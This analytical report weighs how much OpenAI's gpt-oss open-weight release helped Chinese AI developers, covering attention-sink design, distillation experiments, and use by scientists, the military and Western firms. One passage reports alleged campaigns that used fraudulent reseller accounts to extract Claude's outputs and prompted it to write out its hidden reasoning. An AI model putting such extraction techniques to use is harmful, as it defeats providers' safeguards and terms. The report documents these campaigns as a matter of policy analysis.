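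*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with another kind of learned sink. Each head had an extra learned key, a list of numbers that the head scored as if it were another token. The extra key drew a lot of attention even when training could change only one of its numbers. When the heads in a layer shared the extra parameters, the attention moved back to the first token. This result, published ten months before gpt-oss, suggested giving each head its own sink.

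A Chinese engineer who followed this research could therefore have come up with the same design. The gpt-oss release added evidence that OpenAI had used it in a strong model with very small windows. Laboratories have far more published ideas than they can test on large models, so it helps to know which ones a leading competitor chose.

We can roughly estimate how much compute such a hint might save, because training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Each version of Xiaomi's 32-billion-parameter model therefore took about 5 × 10^22 operations for the first 250 billion tokens. Training MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10^24, roughly fifty times as much. Testing one idea this way takes about 2% as much compute as the final training run, and testing twenty would take around 40%. The hint is more useful to a laboratory with many promising ideas than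 to one that was about to test the sink anyway.

Two other Chinese developers tested a learned sink and decided against it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that MiniMax tried a "GPT-OSS-style" sink on a model with about 10 billion parameters. The sink took most of the unneeded attention in some heads, but the first token still did in others. MiniMax found no consistent improvement in how well the model predicted text, so it left the sink out.

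MiniMax's design may explain why its result differs from Xiaomi's. Its attention heads select which blocks of earlier text to attend to, and they usually include the first block, so they can still use the natural sink. In most of Xiaomi's layers, heads can no longer attend to the first token after 128 tokens, so a learned sink should help more there.

StepFun compared a learned sink with a gate on a 100-billion-parameter model. The gate reduces a head's output by an amount that depends on the text, whereas a learned sink has the same value for every text. The model with the gate did better on all six tests, averaging 64.4 compared with 62.5, and StepFun adopted the gate.

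Other researchers have found gates effective. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. On a long-text test at 128,000 tokens, the model scored 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it.

Without gpt-oss, Xiaomi might have found the learned sink in the earlier research, used a gate, or kept full attention for longer. StepFun's results suggest that a gate could have worked at least as well, although StepFun used larger windows than Xiaomi. Neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek estimates how much time gpt-oss saved. Xiaomi's report came five months after gpt-oss, which shows how quickly a Chinese company could use the idea, but not how long it would have taken to find a substitute. On this evidence, the sink probably sped up Chinese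 AI work only slightly.

### Disclosing a method and supplying a capability

A release can supply a capability, which users with suitable hardware can use at once. It can also disclose a method for building other models. The method is useful only to a laboratory that can train models, and the benefit may take months to appear, but it can improve even a model that is already ahead of the released one.

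The formula for the value of a release can include both:

V = max(0, W − B) + M

W is the capability of the released model, and B is the rival's baseline. M is the value to the rival's later models of what it learns from the release, not counting the use of the released model's outputs as training text. Even when W is no greater than B, M is positive if the release contains a useful method that the rival didn't know and wouldn't soon have found.

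Benchmark scores are a poor measure of M, because a developer can build an excellent model entirely from published methods, and a mediocre model can contain an important new one. Estimating M would require comparing the released model's design with what Chinese laboratories already know. M also changes over time. Xiaomi and DeepSeek have now published the formula for the sink, so Chinese developers would learn nothing new about it from another Western model with the same sink.

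OpenAI could have disclosed the sink without publishing any weights, since one sentence and the formula in a paper would have been enough for Xiaomi to run its tests. Once it published the weights, keeping the sink secret would have been much harder, because any software that runs the model has to implement the sink.

The weights also let outsiders check how well a design works. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports measurements from inside gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, showing that some layers still put a lot of attention on the first token despite the learned sinks. The researchers suggest that the model still uses the first token to carry information because the learned sink can't. MiniMax later saw heads in its own test model rely on the first token in the same way. A laboratory that had examined gpt-oss could have known about this limitation before it trained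 anything.

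## Training on the outputs of a matched model

A laboratory can also use gpt-oss for distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Chinese laboratories could instead use DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3, which were about as good, but gpt-oss can still be useful because a student copies how its teacher works through problems as well as its correct answers. In one experiment, students trained on gpt-oss outputs were about as accurate at maths as students trained on R1 outputs and wrote roughly a quarter as much text. When Chinese researchers used gpt-oss to train Chinese models, however, it was often a worse teacher than Chinese models were.

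The formula for the value of a release therefore needs one more term:

V = max(0, W − B) + M + D

D is how much better the rival's later models become when the released model is one of their teachers. The baseline is the best models the rival could train without the release, using Chinese teachers and any closed Western models it can access. Like the first term, D cannot be less than zero.

### How distillation works

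A typical run has four steps:

1. The laboratory collects questions, preferably ones with known answers, such as competition maths problems.
2. The teacher answers each question, writing out its reasoning trace before the final answer.
3. The laboratory throws away answers that are wrong, cut off or repetitive.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

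In the last step, the program goes through the teacher's text one token at a time and calculates

loss = −log(p)

where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and log is the natural logarithm. If the student gave that token 50%, the loss is 0.69. If it gave it 1%, the loss is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the text. A key step in a proof and a filler phrase like "Okay, let's see" count in the same way, so a student picks up its teacher's habits along with its mathematics.

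An older method, logit distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including the ones the teacher didn't write. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone. But *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method requires access to them and becomes unworkable when the two models split text into tokens differently. gpt-oss and Qwen do, so an Alibaba engineer would find it much easier to use only gpt-oss's text.

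### Why open weights help

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says distillation matters most near the start of a reasoning model's training. The teacher's traces give the student its first reasoning habits, and a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning follows. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the traces.

Developers of closed models hide their models' reasoning traces because competitors could train on them. Lambert recalled in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026) that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing traces and using them for R1. Google also stopped showing Gemini's traces, probably for fear of distillation. The terms of service for closed models have long forbidden customers to train competing models on the outputs.

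None of these restrictions applies to gpt-oss. Anyone with the weights can also use it to score text that a student model wrote, which some newer distillation methods require. Yan and colleagues note that this is typically impossible with proprietary models.

But Chinese laboratories could already do all of this with R1 and Qwen3, whose weights were also public. gpt-oss gave them one more unrestricted teacher model, so its value depends on whether training on its outputs added anything that training on the others' outputs didn't.

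### Mowshowitz's prediction

In August 2025 Mowshowitz feared that Chinese companies would "rush to distill, build upon and hybridize" gpt-oss, release many new models within months, and narrow the gap with American models. He also feared that people would then cite those models as proof that export controls had failed. He reasoned that gpt-oss had suddenly made good training text much cheaper, because it was small and strong for its size, and its reasoning was visible. He accepted that nobody would bother if gpt-oss wasn't good enough.

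The LessWrong commenter who pointed out that Chinese laboratories already distilled their own models thought gpt-oss's outputs weren't useful to them. Alibaba had a Qwen model that matched gpt-oss-120b on the tests where gpt-oss-120b did best and was more dependable elsewhere. Generating text faster with gpt-oss would not help Alibaba if it didn't want the text.

The gap did narrow on some measures, including AISI's hacking tests. This is weak support for Mowshowitz, because Chinese developers were also improving their own methods and collecting text from much stronger closed models. Evidence that they had trained on gpt-oss's outputs would be better support, but there is little of it.

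Alibaba Cloud provided the clearest case of a Chinese company naming gpt-oss as a teacher, five months after the release. Yan and colleagues started with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that didn't write long reasoning traces. They trained it on about 448,000 examples in maths, programming, science and following instructions, nearly all written by gpt-oss-120b. They had to remove many of the teacher's answers because it tended to repeat itself.

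The student model's score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 47.4 to 83.3, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 35.1 to 67.5. Alibaba had already released its own reasoning version of the same small model, which scored 81.3 and 55.2. Using an American teacher model, Alibaba's engineers beat the company's own product of that size, at least on programming.

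Much of the credit may belong to Yan and colleagues' training methods. They chose gpt-oss partly to show that these methods work across unrelated model families, and they also tried a Chinese teacher, Qwen3-Next-80B. A student trained on 25,000 maths solutions from Qwen scored 71.3 on AIME 2025, while one trained on 50,000 from gpt-oss scored 71.9. With more varied answers from both teachers, the scores were 70.2 and 76.1, respectively. gpt-oss may well have been the better teacher, but it also supplied twice as much training data.

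This is a research model small enough for a laptop, so it is little evidence of whether gpt-oss helped train any of the large models that lead the Chinese rankings. Chinese academics have used gpt-oss as a teacher too, mainly to study distillation itself. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of open-weight reasoning models usually keep their fine-tuning data secret, so a laboratory could have used gpt-oss for a flagship model without anyone outside knowing. The public record therefore neither shows nor rules out the rush that Mowshowitz predicted.

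### The same accuracy with less text

*Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss directly with R1, the leading Chinese teacher. The researchers, from Nvidia and the Israeli research group Dicta, had gpt-oss-120b solve 300,000 maths problems for which Nvidia had already published R1's solutions. They kept the 242,000 problems that both models got right, which largely removed differences in correctness and left differences in how the models reason.

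The most obvious difference was length. R1 wrote about 15,500 tokens per problem and gpt-oss about 3,500.

The researchers then trained each of two 12-billion-parameter students twice, once on R1's solutions and once on gpt-oss's. One student was Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, whose earlier training had included some of R1's reasoning. The other was Mistral Nemo, which came out before reasoning models existed and had been trained on none. In the accuracy figures below, a problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right.

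| Student and test | Solved, gpt-oss as teacher | Solved, R1 as teacher | Tokens per answer, gpt-oss | Tokens per answer, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron, MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1,350 | 5,931 |
| Nemotron, GSM8K | 97.0% | 97.7% | 375 | 2,010 |
| Mistral, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 88.8% | 88.0% | 3,456 | 14,293 |
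| Mistral, GSM8K | 96.4% | 97.2% | 609 | 3,883 |

The largest difference in accuracy, on AIME 2025 with the Mistral student, is two problems out of 30. Even that may be an effect of answer length. The evaluation capped answers at 32,768 tokens, and R1's student averaged 29,328, so many of its answers were probably cut off.

Shmidman and colleagues conclude that a company could serve a model trained on gpt-oss's outputs at about a quarter of the cost of one trained on R1's. The saving was smaller on AIME, the hardest test, where the models trained on R1's outputs produced about two and a half times as much text as those trained on gpt-oss's, compared with four to six times as much on the easier tests.

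Short traces also take less computation to produce. gpt-oss uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as R1 and wrote less than a quarter as many tokens, so generating the training set took very roughly a thirtieth as much computation. For a Chinese laboratory short of chips, this saving could matter as much as the later ones.

So a teacher that was no more accurate than R1 gave its students something R1 hadn't. But a Chinese laboratory may not have needed gpt-oss to get it. It could have asked R1 for several solutions to each problem and kept the shortest correct one, or rewarded short answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't test either method or try Qwen3 as a teacher.

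The accuracy scores also give a student that solves a problem once in eight attempts the same credit as one that solves it every time, so one set of students could be much more reliable than the other. All the students trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on gpt-oss's short solutions went through each one about 13 times, while those trained on R1's went through each one about three times. The result covers only maths, and neither student model was Chinese.

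### Chinese models as students

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere, reports a broader comparison that included Chinese student models. The researchers had 11 teacher models each solve the same 5,000 maths problems, then trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. The table gives average scores on four maths tests for five of the teachers and three of the students.

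| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 22.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 28.2 |

gpt-oss-120b was a worse teacher than R1 or Qwen3 235B for all five students. It came second to last every time, ahead of only Microsoft's Phi-4. The tiny Qwen3-4B Thinking, which scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b on the tests, was a far better teacher. A laboratory choosing among these models for this job would have had no reason to pick gpt-oss.

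Yang and colleagues think its style was too unfamiliar to the students. They measured how well one student, Qwen2.5-7B, could predict each teacher's text before training. It gave the smaller gpt-oss model's tokens an average probability of about 26%, compared with 44% for R1's and 52% for those of Qwen3-8B, its best teacher. Very predictable text wasn't ideal either, because the student had little to learn from it. The best teachers wrote tokens to which the student gave fairly low probabilities but which it still ranked near the top of its predictions.

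Similarity between Qwen teachers and Qwen students can't explain all of this, because the American student, Llama, also did much worse when trained on outputs from gpt-oss than on outputs from R1.

Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to D in either direction. Lambert reports the same from fully open projects such as OLMo, whose developers have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers. The best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". A Western release that scores below Chinese models on every benchmark could still be an excellent teacher, although gpt-oss apparently wasn't in this case.

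The result was more extreme for programming. Huang and colleagues, also at Shanghai AI Laboratory, used gpt-oss-120b to teach Qwen3-8B, which was already a reasoning model. They first trained Qwen on answers to 80,000 programming-contest questions that gpt-oss wrote alone, then on answers in which gpt-oss wrote the parts that solve the problem and Qwen wrote the connecting phrases.

| Programming test | Qwen3-8B before | After text by gpt-oss alone | After mixed text |
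|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.1 | 41.3 | 62.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 49.6 | 36.6 | 55.4 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 25.4 | 22.1 | 36.7 |
| OJBench | 18.8 | 8.7 | 25.4 |

Training on text written by gpt-oss alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on every programming test and more than halved it on OJBench. Training on the mixed text raised its score on every test, even though gpt-oss had written more than three quarters of the tokens. The gpt-oss text clearly contained programming knowledge that could help Qwen3-8B, but when the text was entirely in gpt-oss's style, the harm outweighed that benefit.

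The two models take turns writing the mixture. One writes up to 20 tokens, a small third model finds where the useful part ends, and the program deletes the rest before the other model continues. This only works if the laboratory can stop the teacher in the middle of its reasoning and insert the other model's words, which is easy with open weights and very hard with a closed service that hides its reasoning traces.

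Chinese teachers can be used the same way, though. Training on R1's text alone also made Qwen3-8B worse, and mixing helped there too. Mixed text beat pure text by 16.8 points with gpt-oss, 3.5 with R1 and 1.1 with Qwen3 235B. The differences suggest that gpt-oss's style suited the student worst, but they don't show which teacher produced the best student.

These results seem to conflict with Alibaba Cloud's, where a Qwen model gained more than 30 points from gpt-oss. The students' starting points probably explain much of the difference. Training on gpt-oss's text could disrupt the way Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason at length, whereas Alibaba's student hadn't yet learned to do so. When Huang and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, before its reasoning training, gpt-oss's text helped, but the student still scored well below the ordinary Qwen3-8B. But a larger model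 that had also been trained to reason, Qwen3-30B, gained a point or two from gpt-oss text alone.

The amount of text probably matters too. Yang and colleagues used only 5,000 problems, which may be too few for a student model to adapt to an unfamiliar style. The studies with hundreds of thousands of examples had better results.

A major Chinese laboratory could produce that much text and adapt it to its student models, but its own models would be just as good as the foreign one and easier to learn from. The teams most likely to benefit are those building small models for maths or programming, where short answers save money.

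### Closed models as teachers

Chinese laboratories have also gone to considerable trouble to learn from closed Western models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

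They mostly wanted skills where Claude was ahead, such as programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Because Claude's reasoning was hidden, DeepSeek asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

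By then gpt-oss had been free for six months, with full traces and no risk of an account ban. These laboratories still took the risk and expense of getting text from Claude, which suggests that gpt-oss was no substitute for what they wanted. They may have used gpt-oss as well, but they evidently thought a stronger model was worth far more trouble.

OpenAI's complaints about distillation suggest the same thing. When it made them, it was already giving away a model that anyone could distil. In February it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to extract outputs from American models, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). In September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

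The accusations grew over the year. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies named six Chinese companies in a September advisory and that Anthropic blamed seven laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that one campaign by Alibaba targeted Claude's reasoning and involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total.

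When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said that distillation was common in the industry. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). He is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate when laboratories use it on their own models, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

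It's much harder to tell how far these campaigns improved Chinese models. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published no measurements of the effect. It also competes with the Chinese companies and wants stricter export controls. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That was enough to make a real difference, since the main fine-tuning set for OLMo 3 had 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next big model.

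For a small model, 150,000 examples can be plenty. Alibaba Cloud's researchers used only 105,000 from gpt-oss to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 77.3 on three tests, compared with 74.8 for Alibaba's own reasoning version. A flagship model needs more than a teacher's examples because much of its ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which it has to learn from its own attempts, and a teacher can't supply those. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less over time, though it remains useful when a laboratory moves into a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

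Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise thinks that distillation gives reasoning training a good start but isn't the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and that it would most affect independent labs that lack the data that companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have.

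If Washington managed to cut off that access, Western open-weight models would become more useful as teachers, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer alternatives. Most of the benefit would come from a release that was ahead of Chinese models in some field. In other fields, the laboratories would still have their own models, which were better teachers than gpt-oss for every student model that Yang and colleagues tried.

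## Which Chinese developers and institutions would gain

Alibaba, a provincial university and an army research institute start from different baselines, so a release that is worthless to one can be useful to another. Research papers and military tenders partly show what such users choose. Most scientists at Chinese institutions who pick an open-weight model now pick a Chinese one, and military buyers ask for DeepSeek by name. But a sizeable minority of those scientists still use other countries' open models, and some kinds of borrowing leave almost no public record.

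### Baselines by actor

To allow for these differences, give each actor k its own version of the formula:

V_k = max(0, W − B_k) + M_k + D_k

As before, M_k covers what the actor learns from the release's design and D_k what it gains from training on the outputs.

A leading laboratory like DeepSeek or Moonshot can use its own unreleased models, so its baseline may be higher than rankings of Chinese open models show. A Western release that beats every Chinese open model may therefore add little to what the laboratory can already do. But the laboratory also trains new models, so it can gain through the other two terms, as Xiaomi and DeepSeek did when they adopted design ideas from gpt-oss.

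For a university group that uses models only as tools, M_k and D_k are zero, so it gains only if the release beats the best model it can run on its own machines or afford through a service. An army institute can't send classified data to an outside service, so it has to choose among models it can host itself.

Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026 by the American start-up Thinking Machines, shows how much the baseline can matter. The model handles text, images and audio. Thinking Machines compared it with two of Alibaba's audio models, the open Qwen3-Omni and the newer Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus, whose weights Alibaba has not released. The last two columns apply the formula's first term to each test.

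| Audio test | Inkling | Qwen3-Omni (open) | Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus (closed) | Gain over the open model | Gain over the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MC | 56.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 19.0 |
| MMAU | 77.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0 | 0 |
| VoiceBench | 91.4 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 11.6 | 6.3 |

On these tests, an organization that depends on Alibaba's open model would gain nearly twice as much from Inkling as Alibaba would. An institute that has to keep its recordings on its own machines would be in this group, because it could not use Alibaba's service. A company willing to use the service would gain only as much as Alibaba.

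Thinking Machines chose the models in this comparison and may have left out a better Chinese open model for audio. Alibaba may also have had a stronger audio model in-house by July. Chinese users had little to gain from Inkling for images, because the open model Kimi K2.6 beat it on every image test in Thinking Machines' table.

The groups with the most to gain from Inkling may not be able to run it. It has 975 billion parameters, so even in the compressed format that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, it would take up about 518 GB and need at least seven 80 GB GPUs.

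A small institute can also use versions of Chinese models that other people have improved. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 adapted versions, using test scores up to March 2025. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and their advantage was largest among small models. Selecting the best of so many attempts somewhat overstates that advantage. Still, a small institute should probably compare a Western release with a good adapted version of Qwen, which may be better at the institute's task than the model Alibaba published.

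The military's baseline is the hardest to establish, because Chinese companies could give it models they haven't published. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that people associated with a Chinese military cyber-intelligence unit made several visits to the headquarters of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives concluded from this, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of communication. Their report doesn't describe the conversations. If the military gets unreleased models this way, its baseline is close to the laboratories' own.

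### What developers build on

Derivatives, the new models developers make by adapting existing ones, are one measure of whether people still choose Western models. Lambert and Brand counted derivatives on Hugging Face whose uploaders had tagged the original model, leaving out any with five or fewer downloads. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026.

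Nearly all of the Chinese share belongs to Qwen, whose share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, puts the total number of Qwen derivatives on the site at more than 100,000.

All these figures are global, so a fine-tuned version of Qwen counts as one derivative whether a student in Boston or Beijing made it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 new derivatives came from China. If 30 of the 100 start from non-Chinese models, Chinese developers could have made all 30 or none, so the share of their work that builds on foreign models could be anything from zero to 75%.

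The figures show that developers in general have moved away from Llama, once the usual choice, but benchmark rankings don't fully explain what they moved to. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its size class. They found that gpt-oss-120b reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Many people evidently wanted gpt-oss-120b even though stronger Chinese models were available. Some of them may have been in China, but the download counts can't show how many.

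### What scientists use

Research papers are more helpful because they usually state where the authors work. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 published between January 2023 and June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Dunivin trained classifiers to exclude passing mentions and statements that AI had helped write the paper.

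Papers that used only one family of models, such as Qwen or GPT, are the most informative because the researchers picked that family over the others. A paper that compares ten families may include gpt-oss for completeness. Of the 16,125 single-family papers from the first half of 2026, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% used Llama, 3.0% used DeepSeek and 0.7% used gpt-oss.

These percentages are also global, but Dunivin estimated separate ones for authors at Chinese institutions, adjusting for research field. The table gives those estimates for single-family papers in 2026. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

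| Authors | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Only 2.2% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2023, so the shift to Chinese models has been fast. Even so, about 29% of authors at Chinese institutions who chose an open-weight model in 2026 chose one from outside China. That share is too large to be explained by a few authors not knowing about Qwen.

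Authors with no link to China showed a similar preference for non-Chinese models. About 33% of those who chose an open-weight model chose a Chinese one, even though Chinese models led the rankings. If scientists just picked the strongest open model, authors with and without links to China would choose alike. Language, habit and what colleagues already use probably matter a great deal, so a new Western model wouldn't necessarily win over Chinese scientists by being slightly better.

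The 15% at Chinese institutions covers Llama, Gemma and many older academic models as well as gpt-oss, so it does not measure interest in gpt-oss. Some of the researchers may also have started their projects before good Chinese alternatives existed. The number of gpt-oss papers gives a rough upper limit on the model's use in Chinese research. Chinese institutions produced 24.8% of the 2026 papers whose authors Dunivin could place in a country. If that share holds for all the single-family papers, Chinese institutions produced about 4,000 of them. Only 105 of the single-family papers used gpt-oss, so even if all 105 came from China, fewer than 3% of the Chinese papers relied on it.

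Paper counts can understate what gpt-oss has to offer. Kimi is one of the strongest open model families in the world, but it appeared in only 19 single-family papers, far fewer than gpt-oss. Kimi models are too large for most university computers. Published research also lags behind new releases, so many of the papers from early 2026 must describe work that began before gpt-oss came out. Dunivin expects use of gpt-oss to rise over the following year.

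The percentages by institution are also less certain than they look, because Dunivin had no country information for about a third of the papers that used open-weight models, compared with less than a fifth of those that used closed ones. The gap between 37.1% and 9.2% is large enough that it would remain even with substantial error, but the difference between 15.0% and 18.5% might not.

Nearly half of the papers from Chinese institutions used a closed model, probably GPT in most cases, since GPT dominates the closed models in the full sample. A scientist with access to a recent GPT model gains little from a weaker open one unless they need to keep data private, modify the model or keep it from changing. Scientists with those needs may still value the weights, but Qwen offers the same advantages.

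Jin and colleagues found more continued use of American models. They write that Chinese developers "extensively adopted" American open models, and that research papers from Chinese companies mention Chinese models only somewhat more often than American ones. If they are right, the spread of Qwen didn't end Chinese interest in Western releases.

But their measure of Chinese developers is weak. They counted how often people copied a model's code repository on GitHub and guessed each person's country from the time of day. Their rule assigns 18 of the 24 hours to China, so it must also count many developers in Europe, India and elsewhere as Chinese. The company results identify nationality more reliably but cover only 11 Chinese company groups. They are also based on models named in a paper's title or abstract, and researchers often name a model there because they are testing it, not because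 they rely on it.

The two studies also have different results for scientists. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, while Dunivin estimates that Chinese institutions use them four times as often as authors with no link to China. Dunivin's figure is the better guide to what people choose, because it comes from the full text of the papers and separates using a model from mentioning it. Neither study gives gpt-oss's share among Chinese users, and Jin and colleagues didn't track gpt-oss.

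### Military buyers and researchers

In 2024 the best-known example of Chinese military use of a Western open model was ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Six Chinese researchers from three institutions developed it, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024). Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorized. But Meta had few ways to enforce those terms because the model was public (Daily Maverick, 2024).

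Llama 2 was a sensible choice for a team that needed to modify a model and keep it on its own machines. But by the time Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the military was already looking at Chinese alternatives. IANS reports on an October 2024 procurement notice for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.

DeepSeek became the model that PLA tenders requested most often in 2025. Reuters, in a report carried by Taipei Times (2025), counted a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reviewed thousands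 of AI-related documents from three years and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek. The intended uses include translation, flight-path analysis, control of groups of unmanned vehicles and training for cyberattacks.

The apparent switch from Llama to DeepSeek may reflect a difference in the kind of evidence available for the two periods. ChatBIT is a research project known from a published paper, while the later documents list what buyers wanted to procure. A military researcher could still be fine-tuning Llama without anyone issuing a tender for it. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concluded in June 2025 that military intelligence work had very likely used both foreign models, including Meta's and OpenAI's, and domestic ones. McFaul and Bresnick say that public procurement documents don't allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA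 has adopted.

Military buyers also care about more than a model's ability. Cheung and Lau describe PLA authors who praise DeepSeek because it is cheap, runs on Huawei's chips and makes the armed forces less dependent on Western suppliers. Buyers with those priorities would probably not choose a Western model just because it scored a few points higher.

Chinese military buyers' preference for domestic technology isn't absolute. In many of the documents McFaul and Bresnick read, buyers require domestic products, but in others they request Nvidia chips, including some that the United States doesn't allow China to buy. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s. Some military buyers will evidently take an American product if it is sufficiently better than the Chinese one, and model weights are much easier to get than restricted chips.

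That laboratory wanted the chips for research with two language models, listed in the request as DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The well-known 70B DeepSeek model is based on Llama and was released alongside R1, so the laboratory was very probably planning to use American weights under a Chinese name. Anyone counting brand names in tenders would record the laboratory as using only Chinese models.

The PLA may need models smaller than DeepSeek R1. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at an army academy think R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. A model like gpt-oss-20b would be easier to fit, but the PLA can already download Qwen models in small sizes.

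### Western companies that use Chinese models

When the better open models come from a rival country, companies may rely on them and can face political scrutiny at home, as Airbnb has in the United States. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on the Chinese model Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). His remark helped prompt an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

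Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor all used Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the purposes. According to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), House committees found that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

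These companies could have paid for stronger closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The committees concluded that cost, the freedom to customize and near-frontier performance drew American companies to Chinese models. So a company may adopt a foreign open model even when it has access to a better one. This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument about gpt-oss, because a Chinese company with access to Kimi K3 could likewise prefer an American model that is cheaper to run.

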